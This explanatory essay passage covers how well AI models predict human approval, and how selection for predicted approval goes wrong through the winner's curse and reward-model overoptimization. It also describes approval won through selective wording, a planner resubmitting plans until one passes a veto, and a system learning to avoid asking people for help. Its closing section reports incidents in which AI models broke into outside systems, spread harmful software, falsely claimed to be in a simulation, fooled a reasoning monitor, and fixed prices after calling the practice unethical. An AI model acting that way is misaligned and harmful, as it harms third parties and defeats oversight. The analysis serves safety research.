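Giving the models an age and gender to play didn't help, so Russo and colleagues tried giving them values instead. They sorted the values in people's comments into 60 types, such as honesty, care and child welfare, and counted how often each appeared. For each topic, they then generated a mix of values with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard formula for producing random sets of proportions:

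topic mix ~ Dirichlet(10 × overall mix)

The overall mix keeps each topic close to what people on the forum usually care about, and the number 10 sets how close. A higher number would make the topics more alike.

To forecast opinion on a dilemma about a family, the method draws a small set of values from the family mix for each simulated person. One might get 50% honesty, 30% care and 20% fairness, and another might get mostly loyalty. The model judges the dilemma once with each set, and the proportion of "acceptable" verdicts is the forecast. This cut the average error from 22 points to 8. Using the six broad categories of moral foundations theory instead of the 60 values brought no improvement, so the detail seems to matter.

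On the dilemmas with the least agreement, the average miss fell from 31 points to 5, which is surprisingly low. The totals work out at exactly 32 human verdicts per dilemma. Even a model that knew the true split on a near-tie would miss by about 7 points if it expressed that knowledge through 32 independent answers:

0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32) ≈ 0.07

Always predicting a 50–50 split would miss by about 5 points on dilemmas where the majority is between 50 and 60%. The result on divided cases may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to predict even splits. But that tendency can't explain the overall error of 8 points, because predicting an even split on every dilemma would miss by 25.

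The value counts came from the same forum as the verdicts. Russo and colleagues pooled them by topic, so the counts didn't reveal the verdict on any particular dilemma, but they did describe the people whose opinions the model had to predict. To use the method elsewhere, a developer would need similar comments from the people a plan affects. Asking the model directly for the share who would approve takes less work, and it roughly halved GPT-5's error in Dillion's experiment.

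A model may add only a little where good surveys already exist. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicts how groups of Europeans will answer survey questions. On questions kept out of its training, about 4.5% of people would have had to change their answer to match its forecast. The error was 5.6% when the national figure was used as the forecast, and 5.1% for an ordinary statistical model. This was a fairly easy test of new questions, because they came from the same families of surveys that the system had trained on.

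### Predicting one person

Some of the best evidence on individuals comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which the team has since redone with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, including 150 core questions from the General Social Survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family. Two weeks later they answered the questions again.

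The researchers then gave Claude different information about each person and had it predict that person's survey answers. They removed questions whose answers overlapped substantially with the information provided.

| Source of the prediction | Matches with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
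| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With both the interview and the survey, Claude was 92% as accurate as the person's own later answers (72.8 / 79.5). That sounds close to perfect, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on the same measure. It is more informative to ask how far the model got from the most common answer towards the person's own consistency:

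(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

By this measure, Claude covered two thirds of the distance with full information and only 5% with demographic details. Knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics did little to help it predict how they would differ from everyone else.

A model could predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them, because both sets of their answers contain some randomness. Suppose everyone has a usual answer to each yes-or-no question and gives it with probability p. Their two answers then match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 79.5% implies that p is about 0.88, so a model that knew everyone's usual answer could be right 88% of the time. The real questions often had more than two options, and some people are more consistent than others, but the maximum accuracy is probably still above 79.5%.

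The same caution applies to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which describes models of individuals built from more than 500 survey answers per person. Their predictions were 71.7% accurate, which is 87.7% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. A reader can't tell how much of this accuracy comes from knowledge of the individual without knowing how accurate it would have been to always predict the most common answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models' predictions of personality stayed close to the population average, and that a low average error could hide this.

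Park and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing each prediction with the answers Claude gave when it had no information about the person. Predictions from demographic details matched those generic answers 75% of the time and the person's own answers only 61% of the time. Predictions from the interview and survey matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's own answers 73% of the time, so the richer information did help Claude predict individuals.

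An interview shorter than two hours may provide much of this benefit. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Training can also help. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, reached 75.2% after training on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions. Developers can only train a model this way if they already know which questions will come up.

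Claude still overestimated how closely people's attitudes follow their political ideology. The average strength of the correlation between the two was 0.26 in reality, 0.38 in the predictions made with full information, and 0.57 in the predictions made from demographic details. A system using such predictions would too often assign the conservative view to a conservative, and it would be most likely to be wrong about people who disagree with their own side.

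The study also measured general attitudes rather than reactions to particular plans. In games played for real money, the interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions, and Claude predicted people's choices no better than the sample average did. A household assistant that had interviewed its owner might therefore predict their views on religion quite well but misjudge whether they would mind it spending $200 on a repair.

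### What better data could and couldn't fix

Many of these errors look fixable. Developers could use surveys from more countries to correct the forecasts, and comments from the people a plan affects would help predict how opinion splits. Interviews already improve predictions about individuals, though people would have to be willing to tell a company a great deal about themselves.

Now suppose the city has perfect forecasts for its festival. It knows that 60% of residents would approve, that 80% of those living beside the park would object, and that the man by the gate would be furious. The festival goes ahead if every resident counts equally, but not if the neighbours have a veto. No further data on what people approve of would determine which rule is fair. The city could ask residents which rule they prefer, but it would first have to decide whom to ask.

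A similar difficulty arises when neighbours object for different reasons. Some may dislike the noise, while others may dislike the kind of people who would come. Drexler wanted approval models to cover people's disapproval of one another's preferences, and a good model could forecast both objections equally well. Whether both should count is a moral question, which the standard theory of rational choice doesn't answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

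Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute partly answers this question in a section on using AI for medical research. The report lists the people and bodies with a role in such work, including patients, physicians, citizens' groups, regulators and legislatures. Drexler expected human oversight to remain part of the task, as law and ethics already require, and suggested using models of human concerns to direct people's limited attention to the proposals that need it. Existing institutions would then determine who has a say, and the model would help them learn sooner who is likely to object.

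## Does the accuracy hold when a system is selected for predicted approval?

In nearly all the tests so far, researchers chose the cases before they saw any predictions. A planner that looks for the highest predicted approval uses the predictions to choose. If it compares a hundred plans, people would probably like the one it picks, but probably less than predicted. A predictor can therefore be accurate on average and much less accurate about the plans that a planner picks.

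The same thing happens at auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. Even if the bidders' guesses are right on average, the person with the highest guess wins and tends to pay too much.

### What picking the best of many does

Suppose the true approval of possible plans follows a bell curve (a normal distribution), measured in standard deviations above or below the average plan. The predictor adds an independent error, which also follows a bell curve and has the same spread:

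predicted approval = true approval + error

The correlation between prediction and truth is then 1/√2, or 0.71. Half of the variation in the predictions is error, so on average half of any plan's lead over the others is error too. The best of 100 plans has a predicted score of about 3.5, but its true score is about 1.8.

For any correlation r, the averages for the winning plan are:

predicted approval of the winner = m / r

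true approval of the winner = r × m

Here m is the average highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 2.5 for 100 draws and grows slowly as n increases, never exceeding √(2 ln n), as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes.

| Plans compared | Predicted, r = 0.71 | True, r = 0.71 | Predicted, r = 0.95 | True, r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
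| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Even the weaker predictor is useful. It finds a plan worth 1.8 among the hundred, while a perfect predictor would find one worth 2.5. But the selected plan tends to be worth less than predicted, an effect that *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calls the optimizer's curse. Halving every prediction would make the forecast for the selected plan right on average, but it wouldn't change which plan is selected.

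A high correlation on a varied set of scenarios may overstate a predictor's accuracy on a planner's candidates, because those candidates are usually variations on one plan. Suppose a predictor reaches 0.95 on the varied set. If true approval varies only a third as much among the planner's candidates and the errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to 0.71.

### How more search can make things worse

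With these well-behaved errors, comparing more plans always improves the choice on average. That can change when the predictor makes a large mistake about a rare kind of plan.

In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model usually gives one of two ordinary answers, each 49% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6. The other 2% of the time, it gives an answer with an acceptability of only 0.4, but a misleading feature earns that answer the highest score. If you drew two different answers at random, the score would identify the better one 92% of the time, which would be an excellent test result. The example's figures also determine what happens when a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

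| Answers generated | Chance of keeping the bad answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Selecting a little for predicted approval helps, but selecting heavily gives worse results than not selecting at all. An ordinary test would barely show this, because only about one in 50 test answers would be the bad one. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows more generally that a model can have very low error on past data while a search for the best predicted outcome leads to a rare region where its error is large.

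*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a preference model had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The chatbot in training learned to keep apologising, and the training collapsed. A predictor that overrates long answers, or is too lenient towards the person asking, could similarly push a system to write longer answers or be too lenient.

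The bell curve assumption also matters because it makes enormous errors practically impossible. If errors are heavy-tailed, enormous ones are still rare, but common enough that a very high score usually comes from such an error on an otherwise ordinary plan. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if heavy-tailed errors are independent of true approval, and true approval has much thinner tails, selecting for ever higher scores eventually removes the whole benefit of selection. The chosen plan is then no better than an average one. If the errors are independent and thin-tailed, and true approval has no upper limit, the benefit keeps growing.

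Kwa and his colleagues examined the scores of two open preference models. The scores looked mostly thin-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But the researchers thought the errors were probably not independent of true quality, so their reassuring result may not apply. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) adds that, for one class of heavy-tailed scores, picking the best of n answers is less dangerous than training on the scores, because the highest score grows only slowly with n. Predicting ratings on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 9, rules out enormous errors, but the three-answer problem can arise on any scale.

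### Experiments with a model in place of people

Tracking true approval during heavy selection would take a huge number of human ratings, so researchers often use a large preference model in place of people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes an experiment of this kind at OpenAI, using models based on GPT-3. A preference model with 6 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected answers by a small model's score and checked them with the large model. As selection got stronger, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimization.

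For picking the best of n answers, the true gain followed a simple formula:

true gain = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The quantity under the root is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the preference model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the gain peaks at the best of 100 answers, for example, it returns to zero at the best of about five million. Gao and his colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

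Training a model on the scores produced a similar rise and fall. A common safeguard, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, worked no better than stopping the training early. The researchers pointed out that independent, bell-shaped errors can't produce the fall. They attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those the preference model had learned from. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond a certain length.

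In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used newer models to find out how much more training data helps. A preference model with 70 billion parameters took the place of people. It compared answers to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers recorded the highest true gain that it reached with any number of answers. This peak closely followed

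peak true gain = a + b√(ln M)

where M is the number of comparisons, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the peaks. It explained about 95 to 96% when the researchers added realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels. A formula with ln M instead of its square root fitted the smallest model's results about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

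Either way, the benefit of more data shrinks quickly. By the square-root formula, a second improvement as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, far more than Aouad and his colleagues tested. The peak is also a best case, because they used the large model's scores to find it. A developer without such scores wouldn't know when to stop. As a rough guide, the theory behind the formula suggests letting the KL divergence grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

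*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of such experiments, concludes that systems fail in shared ways but that the evidence doesn't support one universal law. The constants from one experiment may not fit another system.

### What a stand-in can't show about people

A preference model that stands in for people gives each answer one fixed score. Real people disagree in ways that random label noise doesn't imitate, and some of them would notice flaws that no preference model had learned to detect. The large and small models may also share errors, in which case the experiment counts some bad answers as good. Gao and his colleagues acknowledged that, for this reason, their results might not transfer to real people.

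They also pointed out that people sometimes choose what only appears to be right. In an earlier experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A stand-in can't reveal this kind of failure, because the experiment treats its scores as the truth. Aouad and his colleagues left tests with human preferences to future work.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) used real human ratings, including ratings of summaries and translations. The researchers used 30% of the items to forecast how average human ratings would change as selection increasingly favoured items that a predictor scored highly, then tested the forecast on the rest. Forecasts were better when they accounted for how the gain in ratings curves as selection gets stronger, as well as the overall correlation between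 scores and ratings. Two predictors with the same correlation can therefore produce different gains.

But Choi and colleagues tested only very weak selection, up to a KL divergence of 0.1. Picking the better of two answers gives a divergence of 0.19 (ln 2 − 1/2). Their results don't cover the much higher divergences at which the stand-in experiments found a fall.

### Approval won by wording

High approval can be a bad target even when the prediction is correct, because people respond to how someone presents an idea as well as to the idea. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages on why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts included robbing someone at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair and a student had written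 the other, but the participants didn't know this.

Participants tended to find GPT-4's passages more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students', and to agree with them more. The typical participant chose GPT-4 as the more intelligent author in three more pairs than the student, and agreed more with GPT-4 in two more pairs than with the student. The researchers had selected the best student passages from a class of 68, but used GPT-4's first answer each time.

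Both passages on the robbery condemn it for similar reasons. The student writes that the robber hurt an innocent man, while GPT-4 refers to the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". GPT-4's passages were about 25% longer on average, even after the researchers set a length limit. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the higher ratings to style. The original experiment can't rule that out, because the passages in each pair differed in length and wording as well as content.

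Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a more complicated pattern with answers from people and two old GPT-3.5 models. Participants used length, typos and the word "I" to guess whether a machine had written an answer, but these features had little effect on whether they agreed with it. They preferred the models' answers only in dilemmas like whether to push a man off a footbridge to save others, and the preference was clear only for the newer model. Style may have had little to do with this preference, because the newer model endorsed such sacrifices less often than people did, and the researchers measured agreement with the verdict and the explanation together.

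Style therefore probably contributed to GPT-4's high ratings, but neither experiment shows by how much. Garcia and colleagues also found that participants agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whoever the real author was. A predictor trained on reactions to people's proposals might overestimate approval of the same proposals from an AI system.

A planner that selects among descriptions of a plan could get approval for almost anything. If it writes 100 descriptions of the pesticide plan that would kill a region's bees and submits the one with the highest predicted approval, that description probably won't mention the bees. A developer could reduce this risk by having a separate system describe each plan once, in a fixed format that includes its side effects.

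### Defaults, vetoes and requests for help

Most of the uses Drexler proposed in 2019 are milder than maximising predicted approval, and they tolerate different errors:

| Use of the prediction | Errors that do little harm | Errors that do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Default for details nobody specified | Occasional mistakes that the user can correct | Repeated mistakes about the same kind of user |
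| Veto on unacceptable plans | Wrong order among clearly acceptable plans | Rating an unacceptable plan above the cutoff |
| Signal to ask a person | Wrong guess about whether people would approve | Failing to predict that people would care |
| Target to maximise | Overrating every plan by the same amount | Greatly overrating even a rare kind of plan |

In the three-answer example, a system that takes the language model's first answer gives the bad one 2% of the time, while a system that picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers gives it 87% of the time, with the preference model unchanged.

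If the planner keeps revising a rejected plan until it passes, the planner can end up optimizing for passing the veto. Suppose the veto catches 95% of unacceptable plans and its mistakes are independent. If the planner submits 20 unacceptable versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The plans that are selected also look better than they are. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a change that makes a system worse by one point, when measurements have a typical error of one point. The change looks like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement overstates its value by 1.53 points on average, so the change appears to improve the system by about half a point.

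Developers could limit the number of revisions and send the plan to a person after a few rejections. Drexler's suggestion to ask a person when concern is likely has a similar weakness. If training rewards a system for finishing without interruptions, it may learn to find plans that don't lead it to ask, even if they would concern people.

Choosing at random among the top tenth of candidates is a compromise between a veto and a target. In the three-answer example, this gives an average acceptability of 0.80, compared with 0.47 for choosing the highest score out of 100. When errors are well-behaved, the compromise gives worse plans on average, worth about 1.2 instead of 1.8 at a correlation of 0.71. It makes most sense where a rare, large mistake would be much worse than a slightly mediocre plan.

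New human ratings can also help. Gao and his colleagues calculated that retraining the preference model on new feedback during the process should raise the final true score by reducing the errors that make it fall. The true score would still tend to fall short of the predicted one because of noise.

### Predicting disapproval and acting on it

All of these uses assume that the prediction affects what the system does. Drexler's 2023 comment included that condition, since it was about an AI system that at least tries to serve humans. Other systems might predict that people would object and go ahead anyway.

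In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

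Anthropic's researchers then reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause real harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Nobody had asked it to predict human approval, so this isn't a direct test of an approval predictor. Still, a model that recognises its next step could harm strangers has most of the information it needs to predict that they would object.

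Recognising a problem seems to affect a model's behaviour more in some cases than in others. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was significantly less likely to proceed when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic also described a business test in which Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices after it had called the practice unethical.

A separate veto can work even when the acting model doesn't act on its own predictions. Anthropic found that the filters it uses to block dangerous cyber activity in Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. But a monitor that relied on the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated. An approval predictor could make the same mistake if its only input is the planner's account of the plan.
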